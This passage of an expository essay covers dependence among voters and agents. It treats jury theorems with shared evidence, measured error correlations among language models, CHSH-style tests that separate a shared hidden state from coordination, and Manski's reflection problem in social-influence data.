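The correlation between votes does not determine this limit. In the example, the correlation between two voters' being right is 0.0225/0.1875 = 0.12. Suppose instead that voters are right with probability 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.6 on the other half. The average is still 0.75 and the correlation is still 0.12, so in both cases a group of any size is worth at most 8.3 independent voters. But the majority's accuracy now approaches 1 as the group grows, because voters are right more often than not on every question. A three-voter majority is slightly less accurate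 than before, at 0.810 against 0.828. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) explains that pairwise correlation does not determine even a three-voter majority's accuracy, because that also depends on how often all three are right together. Demand and the subsidy were indistinguishable in the two-firm table for the same reason.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number of independent judges is a poor guide to majority accuracy. They measured the errors of language models that judge which of two responses is better. Three strong models from different companies had an effective number of 1.41, and their majority was right on 93.3% of items. A panel of eleven strong and weak models had an effective number of 3.83, but its majority was right on only 91.5%. The panel's members were less accurate on average, which the effective number does not measure.

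### When jurors share the same evidence

In many versions of Condorcet's theorem, votes are independent given the truth, for example given that the defendant is guilty. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is the wrong state to condition on in a courtroom. If we knew that a defendant was guilty and learned that the first ten jurors had voted to acquit, we would infer that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. If the votes were independent given guilt, we could learn nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten.

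In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the evidence, and the evidence affects the votes. This causal structure implies that, given the evidence, the votes are independent of one another and of the truth. Every body of evidence also has an ideal reading, the verdict a perfectly competent observer would reach without knowing the truth. Each juror's probability of agreeing with the ideal reading is above 1/2 and may depend on how clear the evidence is.

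Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, the probability that the majority agrees with an ideal observer's reading of the evidence tends to 1. The probability that the majority is correct tends to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If wind blows an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene, adding jurors will make a wrongful conviction more likely. In the worked example, the 0.3 could come from misleading evidence that each juror has a 0.7 probability of reading as an ideal observer would.

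Earlier models of dependent votes usually did not have this consequence. They included opinion leaders, whom other voters sometimes copy, and schools of thought, which affect several voters at once. Dietrich and List observe that in such models the majority of a large group was still almost certain to be right, as long as the votes were not too highly correlated. Dependence only slowed the majority's approach to certainty as the group grew.

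The model also limits how much anyone can learn from a verdict. Let g be the prior probability of guilt, q₁ the probability that the evidence points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and q₀ the probability that it points to innocence when the defendant is innocent. If a growing jury votes unanimously to convict, the probability of guilt tends to

g q₁/[g q₁ + (1 − g)(1 − q₀)].

With g = 0.5 and q₁ = q₀ = 0.9, the limit is 0.9. A court that convicts only when the probability of guilt exceeds 0.95 could therefore never convict on the votes alone, however many jurors agreed. In Condorcet's model, three unanimous votes to convict from jurors who are each right with probability 0.8 raise the probability of guilt from 0.5 to 0.985. In Dietrich and List's model, if each juror matches the ideal reading with probability 0.8, the same three votes raise it to only 0.888. In a very large jury, a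 unanimous vote to convict is no stronger evidence of guilt than the ordinary result of about 80%, because either result already reveals which way the evidence points.

One objection is that some groups gather new evidence as they grow. If many doctors each run a separate test on the same patient, their votes might be independent given whether the patient has the virus, and the majority's accuracy could tend to 1. But this requires that the tests share no flaw, such as a contaminated reagent from one supplier. A second difficulty is the assumption that jurors usually read every possible body of evidence correctly. If most jurors misunderstand a certain kind of statistical evidence, a large jury will reliably misread it, and its accuracy can be lower than the evidence would allow.

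### Conditioning on every common cause

Voters also share influences other than evidence. Before the financial crisis, economic advisers saw the same reassuring bank balance sheets, and many interpreted them with the same theories. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, therefore condition on all the common causes of the votes, together with the truth. Conditioning on the common causes makes it plausible that the votes are independent, provided that no vote influences another. They include the truth because the theorem concerns whether votes are correct, which depends on the truth as well as on the votes.

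Conditioning on the truth can occasionally create dependence. In slides for a 2011 talk on this work, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe an intelligence agency that wants to know whether a group of suspects will hold a meeting. Each officer watches a different suspect. What the suspects do determines whether the meeting takes place, so the truth is a common effect of what the officers separately observe. Conditioning on it makes their opinions dependent, as conditioning on the newspaper story did for the two coin-tossing firms.

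A richer state makes Condorcet's competence assumption, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, harder to defend. Even if voters are right more often than not across all questions, they are unlikely to be so for every combination of evidence, theories and circumstances. The more we include in the state to secure independence, the more likely it is that some values of the state mislead most voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

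Dietrich and Spiekermann respond with a weaker competence condition. For every amount ε, voters' chance of being right must be 1/2 + ε at least as often as it is 1/2 − ε. They prove that, under this condition and conditional independence, majority accuracy never falls as the group grows. It tends to the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side, so large groups are still fallible.

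We can see why by pairing each misleading kind of question, on which voters are right with some probability p below 1/2, with an equally frequent kind on which they are right with probability 1 − p. For any odd number of voters, the majority's chances of being right on the two kinds add up to 1, so the pair's contribution to the majority's accuracy doesn't depend on the number of voters. On the remaining questions, voters are right at least half the time, so adding voters helps or makes no difference.

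The worked example violates the condition because it has no questions with a competence of 0.7 to match those with 0.3, so accuracy peaks at 19 voters and then declines towards 0.9. The decline is only about 0.002, and it would disappear if voters' competence were 0.7 instead of 0.8 on a tenth of all questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann give a case with a much larger decline. Their experts are right with probability 0.99 on easy problems and 0.49 on difficult ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A single expert is right 74% of the time, but the accuracy of the majority tends to 50% as the group grows. It falls slowly, to about 71% with 101 experts and about 51% with 10,001.

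So whether larger groups do better depends on how often each kind of question arises, and the theorem assumes those frequencies. The answer can also depend on which class of questions is considered. For example, voters who meet the condition across all criminal trials may fail it across trials with a convincing but dishonest witness.

The theorem also requires every voter to be equally competent in given circumstances. If new members are worse than existing ones, a larger group can do worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that a majority of 15 language models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. The paper attributes the result to shared errors, but the weaker models' votes could have contributed too. Dietrich and Spiekermann suggest two defences of larger groups. The organiser can draw members at random, so that a larger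 group is not worse on average, or may not know which people are less competent. In the second case, if the voters are interchangeable to the organiser, a version of the theorem based on de Finetti's result applies to the organiser's beliefs about them.

In Condorcet's model, discussion before a vote looks harmful because it threatens independence. In a model that conditions on common causes, discussion can be worthwhile even when it makes votes more correlated, because sharing information may turn a misleading question into an easy one. But discussion can also spread a mistake that only one member would have made. If a question has no correct answer, as a critic may say of matters of taste, none of these theorems applies.

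### Shared errors in language models

Researchers can measure shared errors by putting the same questions to many language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another 12,032. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time. On the second set, coming from the same company raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture by about 8, but accurate models tended to make the same errors even when they had neither in common. Newer models from different companies also share errors. The three strong judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were all wrong together 7.7 times as often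 as they would have been if their errors were independent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 votes from 28 models and estimated a correlation of about 0.6 between the underlying judgements of open-weight models from different families. After they adjusted for ability and type of task, the effect of belonging to the same family was indistinguishable from zero. Shared components therefore seem to explain only part of the correlation. Similar training text may explain more, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the way questions are built, or mistakes in the answer key, would produce the same pattern.

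## Testing for a shared state when the agents' decision problems vary

Models of juries and forecasts usually assume that a shared state exists. This assumption cannot be tested if the agents always face the same decision problems, because the data then form a single table of how often each combination of choices occurs, and some shared state fits any such table. If the problems vary, the same state has to fit several tables, and there may be no state that does. Physicists developed tests for such a state to study pairs of particles, and economists have since applied them to people and firms.

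### Separable choices

Suppose a regulator offers firms A and B one licence each in every market. A licence covers either the city or the countryside, and the regulator tosses a separate coin for each firm to decide which. Each firm then enters or stays out. With data from enough markets, an analyst can estimate a table of joint probabilities of the firms' choices for each of the four combinations of licences.

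Write x for A's decision problem and y for B's. The choices are separable if a hidden state s generates all four tables through one formula:

P(a, b | x, y) = Σₛ P(s) P(a | x, s) P(b | y, s).

This differs from the earlier mixture formula only by including x and y. Neither appears in P(s), so the state's distribution does not depend on which licences the regulator offers. And y does not appear in A's factor, nor x in B's, so each firm reacts only to the state and its own licence. Brunner, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2013), in *Bell nonlocality*, compare such agents to two students who may agree on a strategy and share any data beforehand, but cannot communicate once they have received their questions.

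Separability still allows strong correlation. For example, each firm might respond to demand as before when it holds a city licence, and toss its own coin when it holds a rural one. Their choices then have a correlation of 0.64 if both licences are for the city and zero otherwise, and demand accounts for all four tables.

The coin tosses make it plausible that the distribution is fixed. If the regulator instead offered city licences mainly in booming markets, the licences would carry information about demand, and the firms' choices could fail to be separable even though the firms never communicated. But without the assumption of a fixed distribution, no data could contradict the hypothesis.

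We can replace a firm's random responses with fixed plans. If a firm enters with probability 0.9 in some state, we can draw its decision in advance, once for each licence, and record the results as part of the state. Given this larger state, the firm follows one of four plans: always enter, never enter, enter only with a city licence, or enter only with a rural one. The two firms therefore have 16 possible pairs of plans, and their choices are separable exactly when they are a mixture of these pairs.

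### No-signalling

Adding up the formula over B's options removes B's factor, since B's probabilities sum to 1 in every state:

Σ_b P(a, b | x, y) = Σₛ P(s) P(a | x, s).

The right-hand side does not contain y, so A's probability of entering with a city licence must be the same whether B holds a city or a rural licence, and likewise for B. Physicists call this condition no-signalling, because if it failed, someone who chose B's problem could use that choice to send messages to an observer of A. Chambers, Masatlioglu and Turansick (2024), in *Correlated choice*, call it marginality.

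Testing for no-signalling is easy and reveals crude forms of coordination. Suppose exactly one of the two firms enters each market. When they hold the same kind of licence, each enters half the time, but when only one holds a city licence, that firm enters 80% of the time. If A holds a city licence, its probability of entering is therefore 0.5 when B also holds one and 0.8 when B does not, which violates no-signalling. Kashaev, Plávala and Aguiar (2024), in *Entangled vs. Separable Choice*, use a pattern of this form to represent wrestlers who rig matches.

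A violation of no-signalling shows that the assumption of a fixed distribution or the assumption of separate responses is false, but it does not show which. Choices can also satisfy no-signalling exactly and still have no shared state that explains them.

### A pattern that no shared state can produce

Suppose the firms always make the same choice, unless both hold city licences, in which case they always make opposite choices.

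| A's licence | B's licence | Both enter | Only A enters | Only B enters | Neither enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | Rural | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Rural | City | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| City | Rural | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| City | City | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Each firm enters half the time in every row, so neither firm's entry rate depends on the other's licence. But Chambers and colleagues show that no pair of plans fits the table. If A's plan is to enter with a city licence, B must enter with a rural one, because the firms match in that combination. A must then enter with a rural licence too, so B must enter with a city licence. But in the table, A and B differ when both hold city licences.

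Kashaev and colleagues describe how two bidders for road contracts could hide collusion in this way. The bidders submit the same bid, high or low, except when both know the auctioneer, in which case exactly one bids high. An investigator who checks only whether one bidder's bidding habits depend on whether the other knows the auctioneer will not detect the collusion.

To measure how far choices are from separable, let E(x, y) be the probability that the firms make the same choice minus the probability that they differ. With R for rural and C for city, define the score

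S = E(R, R) + E(R, C) + E(C, R) − E(C, C).

For a fixed pair of plans, write +1 for entering and −1 for staying out. Each E is then the product of the two choices, and the score is

S = a_R(b_R + b_C) + a_C(b_R − b_C).

If B's plan is the same for both licences, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If it differs, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. Each of the 16 pairs of plans therefore scores 2 or −2, so any mixture of them scores between −2 and 2. The pattern in the table scores 1 + 1 + 1 − (−1) = 4.

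Moving the minus sign to each of the other terms in turn gives three more scores with the same limits. Together these bounds are called the CHSH inequalities, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, who published the original inequality in 1969. They are a version of the inequality John Bell used in 1964 to show that no local hidden state could reproduce the predictions of quantum theory.

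There is a more intuitive way to state the upper bound. Let D(x, y) be the probability that the firms make different choices. Since E = 1 − 2D, the condition S ≤ 2 is equivalent to

D(C, C) ≤ D(C, R) + D(R, R) + D(R, C).

Suppose A's city plan usually matches B's rural plan, B's rural plan usually matches A's rural plan, and A's rural plan usually matches B's city plan. Then A's and B's city plans cannot differ very often, because they can differ only when the plans in at least one of those three pairs differ.

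The firms can violate this bound without matching perfectly. Suppose they produce the original two-firm table, with a correlation of 0.64, in the first three combinations of licences, and the reversed table, with a correlation of −0.64, when both hold city licences. Demand can explain each table separately. But the firms differ 18% of the time in each of the first three combinations, so the bound allows them to differ at most 3 × 18% = 54% of the time in the last, and they actually differ 82% of the time. The score is 4 × 0.64 = 2.56.

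The agents also don't have to make opposite choices in the fourth combination to fail the test. In a classroom example from Kashaev and colleagues, a teacher sometimes corrects the answers of two pupils. Each pupil sits either a midterm or a final, with one true-or-false question. The pupils' answers differ 30% of the time when both sit the midterm. When only one sits the final, they differ 10% of the time in one combination and never in the other. When both sit the final, invigilators prevent cheating and the answers differ half the time, as they would if both pupils guessed. Since 0.5 is more than 0.3 + 0.1 + 0, the answers are not separable, and the score is 2.2. The evidence of tampering is that the answers agree too often in the other three combinations.

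### Fine's theorem

The philosopher Arthur Fine proved in 1982 that, for two agents who each face one of two problems with two options, no-signalling and the CHSH inequalities are together enough for separability. Both conditions are necessary. For example, when exactly one firm enters each market, all four values of E are −1 and the score is −2, which is within the CHSH bounds, but those choices violated no-signalling.

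The theorem extends Suppes and Zanotti's result about joint distributions. A firm holds one licence at a time, so nobody sees what it would have done with the other. Separability holds exactly when some joint distribution over all four choices, one for each firm under each of its two licences, agrees with the four observable tables. *Contextuality, Complementarity, Signaling, and Bell tests* (2022) notes that Fine wrote his inequalities in a different form, from which the CHSH inequalities follow, and that George Boole had studied conditions of this type in 1862.

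Halliwell (2014), in *Two Proofs of Fine's Theorem*, gives a geometric proof for the case in which every choice has probability 1/2. In terms of the firms, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Draw four arrows from one point in space, one for each firm and licence. Let the hidden state be a direction picked at random. A firm enters if the arrow for its licence is within 90 degrees of that direction.
2. Two arrows at an angle of θ degrees then lead to different choices with probability θ/180. So each observed D fixes the angle between one of A's arrows and one of B's.
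3. Lay the arrows out like the ribs of a fan, in the order A-city, B-rural, A-rural, B-city, with the three angles between neighbours set to match the data.
4. Fold the fan until the angle between the two outer arrows matches D(C, C).

The outer angle is largest when the fan lies flat, when it equals the sum of the other three. Folding the fan reduces the outer angle to a minimum that also depends on those three angles. These limits are the CHSH inequalities, so whenever the data satisfy them, the fan can be folded to give the right state. If the angles are large, one has to reverse some of the arrows first. For the firms that scored 2.56, the angles between neighbours are 32.4 degrees, so the outer angle can be at most 97.2 degrees, but it would have to be 147.6 degrees to match the data.

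The score also limits how much of the firms' behaviour a shared state can explain. *Measuring Bell non-locality in the presence of signaling* (2026) lists the 16 pairs of plans and eight other patterns that can be mixed to produce any no-signalling choices in this setting. Each of the eight patterns reaches 4, up to sign, on some version of the score. If a share w of the markets follows such a pattern and the rest follow plans, the score is at most 4w + 2(1 − w). A score of 2.56 therefore requires w to be at least 0.28, so a shared state can account for at most 72% of the markets.

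Satisfying the inequalities does not rule out influence. If B copies A's coin toss 82% of the time, as in the earlier example of influence, and both ignore their licences, demand explains all four tables as well as copying does. The test detects coordination only if the coordination depends on the agents' problems in a way that no fixed mixture of plans can reproduce. The test is still stricter than checking no-signalling alone. A two-agent system that Kashaev and colleagues built with a language model passed the no-signalling test but failed the separability test.

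### Brandenburger's impossibility result

The CHSH argument compares four averages. In the paper that gave a formal condition for Aumann's business-school remark, Brandenburger reached a similar conclusion mostly from what cannot happen, by adapting an argument of the physicist Lucien Hardy. In terms of the firms, suppose all four combinations of licences occur and the following holds:

- When both hold city licences, they never both enter.
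- When A's licence is rural and B's is for the city, A never enters while B stays out.
- When A's licence is for the city and B's is rural, B never enters while A stays out.
- When both hold rural licences, they sometimes both enter.

No shared state with a fixed distribution and separate responses can produce such choices. The proof considers any one value of the state:

1. With two city licences, the probability that both firms enter is an average, over states, of A's probability of entering times B's. Separate responses allow us to write it as a product within each state. The average is zero and no term is negative, so in every state at least one firm is certain to stay out with a city licence.
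2. Suppose that firm is A. Now give B a rural licence. By separate responses, A still stays out, and by the fixed distribution, this state still occurs. B never enters while A stays out in this combination, so B must be certain to stay out with a rural licence in this state.
3. Suppose instead that the firm is B. The same reasoning, with a rural licence for A, implies that A is certain to stay out with a rural licence.
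4. In every state, then, at least one firm is certain to stay out with a rural licence. By the fixed distribution, the same states occur when both licences are rural, so both firms can never enter together. This contradicts the last item on the list.

Brandenburger also showed that both assumptions are needed. If the state's distribution may depend on the licences, the model can reproduce any table: each firm's signal specifies both the licence it holds and the choice it makes, and the firm follows that signal. If the firms need not respond separately, the state can have a single value and the firms' joint choices can follow the observed tables directly, which amounts to assuming that the firms coordinate after they see their licences.

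Brandenburger concluded that coordination must sometimes be a primitive notion in game theory, one that we cannot reduce to individual players responding to correlated signals. This conclusion depends on the signals being independent of the players' decision problems. Brandenburger claimed only that this independence is natural in some cases, such as when each player's problem depends on a private coin toss. It makes no difference whether the players receive their signals before or after they learn their problems.

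Data cannot establish that a pair of choices is impossible, but a similar argument about plans works with small probabilities. If both firms plan to enter with rural licences, then either B would stay out with a city licence, or A would, or both would enter with city licences. Each possibility would produce one of the three supposedly impossible pairs. For separable choices, the probability that both firms enter with rural licences therefore cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities of those three pairs. Under no-signalling, this bound is equivalent to the CHSH bound. If the three pairs are impossible and both firms enter with probability q when both licences are rural, the score is 2 + 4q. The pattern that scores 4 has q = 1/2.

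### Quantum signals

Scores above 2 occur in nature. When two distant observers each have one of a pair of entangled particles and choose between two measurements on it, quantum theory allows a score of up to 2√2, or about 2.83. Boris Tsirelson proved this limit. *Approaching Tsirelson's bound in a photon pair experiment* (2015) reports a measured score of 2.82759 ± 0.00051.

Two firms could in principle use such particles to decide whether to enter a market. Each would choose a measurement based on its licence, and the result would determine whether it entered. If all four combinations of licences are equally common, the firms would produce the required match or mismatch in 85% of markets, compared with at most 75% for firms that share ordinary information. The firms would not need to communicate, and no-signalling would still hold.

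A violation of the CHSH inequalities does not strictly prove that the agents communicated, although Kashaev and colleagues treat it as a sign of hidden communication. Shared quantum devices could also produce a violation, but they are a remote possibility for actual firms and people. A more likely alternative is that the distribution of the shared state changed with the agents' decision problems, for instance because the regulator issued two city licences only in markets with room for one entrant.

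If classical signals could depend on the players' problems, they could reproduce any table, by Brandenburger's construction. Quantum signals can therefore change what players do only if the distribution of signals has to be the same whatever the problems are.

When players have conflicting interests, quantum signals can matter even without entanglement. Wang, Scarpa and Winter (2026), in *Playing Bayesian games better with separable quantum states*, constructed games with an equilibrium that players can sustain by sharing unentangled particles but not by using any classical signal. A shared random variable could produce the same choice probabilities, but some player would then gain by deviating alone, so the choices would not be an equilibrium.

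### Mixtures with negative weights

Chambers and colleagues proved that choices satisfy no-signalling if and only if they are a weighted sum of pairs of plans, with weights that add up to 1 but may be negative. The result holds for any finite number of options and for agents who choose from every possible menu of them. The sum resembles the signed formula for finite exchangeable groups, but its weights are on pairs of plans instead of identical choosers.

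For the pattern that scores 4, we can find suitable weights by counting. Eight pairs of plans score 2, and each of them produces the required match or mismatch in three of the four combinations of licences. The other eight score −2 and get only one combination right. Give each of the first eight a weight of 3/16, for a total of 3/2, and each of the others −1/16, for a total of −1/2. In any given combination, the weighted share of correct results is then

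(3/2)(3/4) − (1/2)(1/4) = 1.

As with exchangeable groups, the negative weights cancel the errors that the positive ones introduce and are not probabilities.

Chambers and colleagues also showed that one can restrict the sum to rational plans, in which each agent ranks the options and always picks the best one available. So data can satisfy no-signalling and be reproduced by rational plans with signed weights, but still be inconsistent with any population of rational agents.

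### When no-signalling is enough

In some models, no-signalling and separability are equivalent. Chambers and colleagues proved this for a joint version of the Luce model, which economists often use for random choice. In the joint version, each pair of options has a positive weight, and the agents choose a pair with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of all available pairs.

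The result has limited use because it holds only when there is no correlation left to explain. Suppose two firms each choose the north or the south, with a weight of 0.41 on each matching pair and 0.09 on each mismatched pair, as in the original table. If both regions are open to both firms, A chooses the north half the time. If the regulator closes the south to B, only two pairs remain, and A chooses the north with probability 0.41/(0.41 + 0.09) = 0.82. This violates no-signalling, because A's probabilities change with B's options. The Luce model avoids such violations only if every pair's weight is the product of a weight for A's option and a weight for B's, which makes the firms' choices independent. With a shared state such as demand, closing the south to B would leave A's probability of choosing the north at one half.

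The other case, which leaves room for correlation, arises when an agent's own choice probabilities determine how often the agent follows each plan, but they usually don't. For example, a firm that enters half the time with either licence may enter half of the markets whichever licence it has and never enter the rest. Or it may enter only with a city licence in half of the markets and only with a rural licence in the other half.

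But suppose city licences are worth more, so that A never plans to enter with a rural licence and stay out with a city one. Only three plans remain. If A enters with probability 0.7 when it holds a city licence and 0.4 when it holds a rural one, it must follow "always enter" in 40% of markets, "enter only with a city licence" in 30%, and "never enter" in 30%.

A's plan can then serve as the hidden state. The probability that A would enter only with a city licence while B makes a particular choice is the probability that A enters and B makes that choice when A's licence is for the city, minus the same probability when A's licence is rural. Monotonicity requires that none of these differences be negative. Kashaev and colleagues show that, for this set of plans, no-signalling and monotonicity are together necessary and sufficient for separability. The pattern that scores 4 fails monotonicity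 because, when B holds a city licence, both firms enter half the time if A's licence is rural but never if A's is also for the city.

Chambers and colleagues proved a result of this kind for rational agents whose rankings vary from one occasion to the next. If at least one agent's choices are consistent with only one distribution of rankings, then no-signalling and a nonnegativity condition on the joint probabilities are enough for separability. This uniqueness condition always holds when one of the two agents has at most three options in total. Kashaev and colleagues proved a converse for general sets of plans. If neither agent's set gives unique weights, some choices satisfy no-signalling and every restriction on the individual agents but are not separable. Since uniqueness becomes unlikely as the number of options grows, analysts will usually need to test separability directly.

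### Adding copies of one agent

Fine's theorem covers two problems with two options each. No one has derived a complete list of inequalities for every number of problems, options and agents. An analyst can instead use a computer to check whether the observed tables are a mixture of pairs of plans, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of problems. If A faces 20 problems with two options each and B faces two such problems, there are 2²² pairs of plans, or about 4.2 million.

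In the August 2026 version of their paper, Kashaev and colleagues give a general test that does not list the plans. It has three steps:

1. Imagine several copies of B, as many as there are problems that B can face.
2. Look for choice probabilities for A and all the copies together, covering every combination of problems they might face, that satisfy no-signalling.
3. Require that A and a single copy, ignoring the others, reproduce the observed tables when one averages over the copies.

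The observed choices are separable if and only if such probabilities exist. The requirements are linear equations and inequalities, so standard software can check them. With 20 problems for A and two for B, the test has 640 unknown probabilities instead of 4.2 million.

If a shared state exists, we can construct the copies by having each one observe that state and respond to it as B would, independently of the others. A and any one copy then behave exactly like A and B, and no-signalling holds for the whole group.

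*General properties of Nonsignaling Theories* (Masanes, Acin and Gisin, 2008) gives a short proof of the other direction, which shows why the number of copies matters. Suppose the copies exist, and give each a different problem, so that one copy of firm B holds a city licence and another a rural one. Together, their choices form a complete list of what B does with each licence, and this list can serve as the hidden state. By no-signalling, its distribution doesn't depend on A's licence. Given the list, B's choice is the entry for B's own licence, and A's choice depends only on the list and A's licence. With fewer copies than problems, the list would be missing entries.

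This proof requires every copy to reproduce the observed tables, while Kashaev's test requires only that the copies reproduce them on average. Shuffling the copies at random removes this difference, because each copy then behaves like the average of all of them. The shuffle also preserves no-signalling.

The pattern that scores 4 fails the test. Suppose one copy of B has a city licence and the other a rural one. If A's licence is rural, A makes the same choice as both copies, so the copies match each other. If A's licence is for the city, A matches the rural copy and differs from the city copy, so the copies differ. Anyone who compared the copies could tell which licence A holds, which violates no-signalling, so the copies cannot exist.

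The argument also works when the firms are less consistent. For the firms that scored 2.56, each copy differs from A 18% of the time when A's licence is rural, so the copies can differ from each other at most 36% of the time. When A's licence is for the city, A differs from the city copy 82% of the time and from the rural copy 18% of the time, so the copies must differ from each other at least 64% of the time. These limits conflict, and requiring the minimum to be no greater than the maximum gives the CHSH inequality again.

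The proof uses only the case in which each copy faces a different problem, so an analyst can drop the other combinations. *Why quantum correlations are shocking* (2024) attributes the resulting condition to Fine. For each of A's problems, there must be a joint distribution of A's choice and B's full list of choices, and the distribution of B's list must be the same for all of A's problems. In the example with 20 problems, using this condition reduces the number of unknowns from 640 to 160. The idea of copying one side appeared in physics before it appeared in economics. *Local Hidden Variable Theories for Quantum States* uses copies of one particle to show that some quantum states cannot violate certain Bell inequalities.

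Large cases remain hard even with these methods. They help most when one agent faces few problems, because the analyst can make copies of that agent. If both firms face 20 problems each, with two options per problem, even the shorter version has about 42 million unknowns, and the version that covers every combination of problems has far more unknowns than there are pairs of plans.

Suppose firms A, B and C each face two problems with two options, and their joint choices satisfy no-signalling. Masanes and colleagues proved that if A's and B's choices violate a CHSH inequality, A's and C's cannot. If both pairs violated one, B and C could adjust their choices until both stood in the same relation to A. They would then be two copies of one agent, and a shared hidden state would have to explain that agent's choices and A's, which rules out a violation. A firm can share a hidden state with any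 number of others, but in this setting, under no-signalling, it can coordinate beyond what a shared state allows with only one partner at a time.

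## Telling a shared state from influence in field data

The regulator's coin tosses made it plausible that the firms' licences were unrelated to their shared state, but field data rarely come from such a procedure. If pupils in one class get similar grades, they may be influencing one another, they may share circumstances such as a teacher, or similar pupils may have ended up in the same class because their parents chose the school for similar reasons. Collecting more grades seldom separates these explanations, so researchers usually need a different kind of data, such as data from random assignment or from a change in what one agent has at stake.

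### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski gave the best-known analysis of this difficulty. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, considered a researcher who observes behaviour in many groups and wants to know whether a group's average behaviour influences its members. Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, uses pupils' achievement to distinguish three possibilities:

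- Endogenous interactions: a pupil's achievement depends on the achievement of the others in the group.
- Contextual interactions: it depends on the others' fixed characteristics, such as their families' income.
- Correlated effects: pupils achieve alike because they have the same teachers or come from similar families.

Endogenous and contextual interactions are forms of influence. Having the same teachers is a shared state, and having similar families is a case of similar people joining the same group.

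Blume, Brock and colleagues set out the linear model in which the problem arises. In a simplified version, a pupil's grade is

yᵢ = k + c xᵢ + d x̄ + J m + εᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the income of the pupil's family, x̄ is the average income in the group, m is the group's average grade, and εᵢ covers everything else about the pupil. The coefficient d measures contextual influence, and J, which is below 1, measures endogenous influence. Averaging over a large group removes εᵢ and gives m = k + (c + d)x̄ + Jm, so

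m = [k + (c + d)x̄]/(1 − J).

The average grade is an exact linear function of average income. Groups with the same average income therefore never differ in their average grade, and a regression cannot separate the effects of the two averages. Substituting for m gives

yᵢ = k/(1 − J) + c xᵢ + [(d + Jc)/(1 − J)] x̄ + εᵢ.

The data determine three numbers, namely the constant and the coefficients of xᵢ and x̄, but the model has four unknowns. Suppose the constant is 10 and both coefficients are 1. At least three accounts fit:

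- Pupils respond to their classmates' grades, with k = 5, c = 1, d = 0 and J = 0.5.
- Pupils respond to their classmates' family income, with k = 10, c = 1, d = 1 and J = 0.
- Pupils ignore one another, but richer schools have better teachers, who add x̄ points to every grade.

The accounts imply different effects of policy. Suppose a tutoring programme directly raises the grades of half the pupils by 10 points. In the first account, the other half gain 5 points because the average grade rises and they respond to it. In the other two accounts, the untutored pupils gain nothing.

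Manski named the reflection problem after a person and their mirror image, which always move together. An observer can't tell which one causes the other to move without some knowledge of optics and people, no matter how many movements they record.

Blume and colleagues show that the problem can disappear if some characteristic affects a pupil's own grade but its group average has no direct effect on anyone. Suppose poor eyesight lowers a pupil's grade by 2 points, and classmates' eyesight matters only through their grades. A group in which everyone has poor eyesight then scores 4 points lower if J is 0.5 and 2 points lower if J is zero. But this works only if groups with poor eyesight don't also have worse teachers, which a researcher cannot establish from the grades alone.

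The researcher must also know whom each person responds to. In a 1991 version of the paper, Manski illustrated this with data on pupils' ability and ethnicity. If each pupil's reference group is everyone with the same ability and ethnicity, the data always fit the hypothesis that pupils match their group's average and ability has no effect of its own. If the reference group is everyone of the same ethnicity, the data also fit the hypothesis that ability and ethnicity matter directly and the group's behaviour does not.

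### Friends who are alike to begin with

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, argue that even data on friendships, which show who could have influenced whom and when, are not enough to tell a shared state from influence. They begin with the question parents ask, whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. Ian might jump after Joey because Joey inspired him, because a shared taste for thrills made them friends, or because the bridge they are both standing on is collapsing. Restraining Joey would tend to keep Ian from jumping only in the first case.

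Homophily, the sociologists' term for the tendency of similar people to form ties, can look like influence. Suppose half of all people are thrill-seekers, who jump with probability 0.9, while everyone else jumps with probability 0.1, and each person decides alone. The choices of two people picked at random are independent. But if friends always share the trait, their choices follow the two-firm table, with a correlation of 0.64. Friendship here is a common effect of two people's traits, so looking only at friends means conditioning on a collider, as the newspaper's readers did with the coin-tossing firms.

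Knowing the order of events doesn't help us tell whether Joey influenced Ian. Joey's choice today is evidence about Joey's trait, which is evidence about Ian's trait because they are friends, and Ian's trait affects what Ian does tomorrow. Joey's choice today therefore predicts Ian's choice tomorrow, even after controlling for Ian's own choice today. In the example, nobody influences anybody, but among people who jump today, those whose friend also jumps today will jump tomorrow with probability 0.89, while those whose friend doesn't will jump with probability 0.5. Shalizi and Thomas prove that without further assumptions, no analysis of such data can separate influence from an unobserved trait that affects both friendship and behaviour. Assuming that all the relationships between the variables are linear isn't enough.

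In a 2007 study of obesity in social networks, Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler proposed a way to tell influence from a shared cause, using friendships that only one person reports. If the named friend's weight predicts the namer's better than the reverse, they argued, influence is the likely reason, because a shared cause such as a new fast-food restaurant would affect both alike. Shalizi and Thomas tested this argument on simulated networks of 400 people who never influenced one another. Each person had a hidden trait and tended to name friends whose trait was closer to the average. If the argument were sound, each direction would give the better prediction about equally often. The named friend was the better predictor in about 77% of 5,000 runs.

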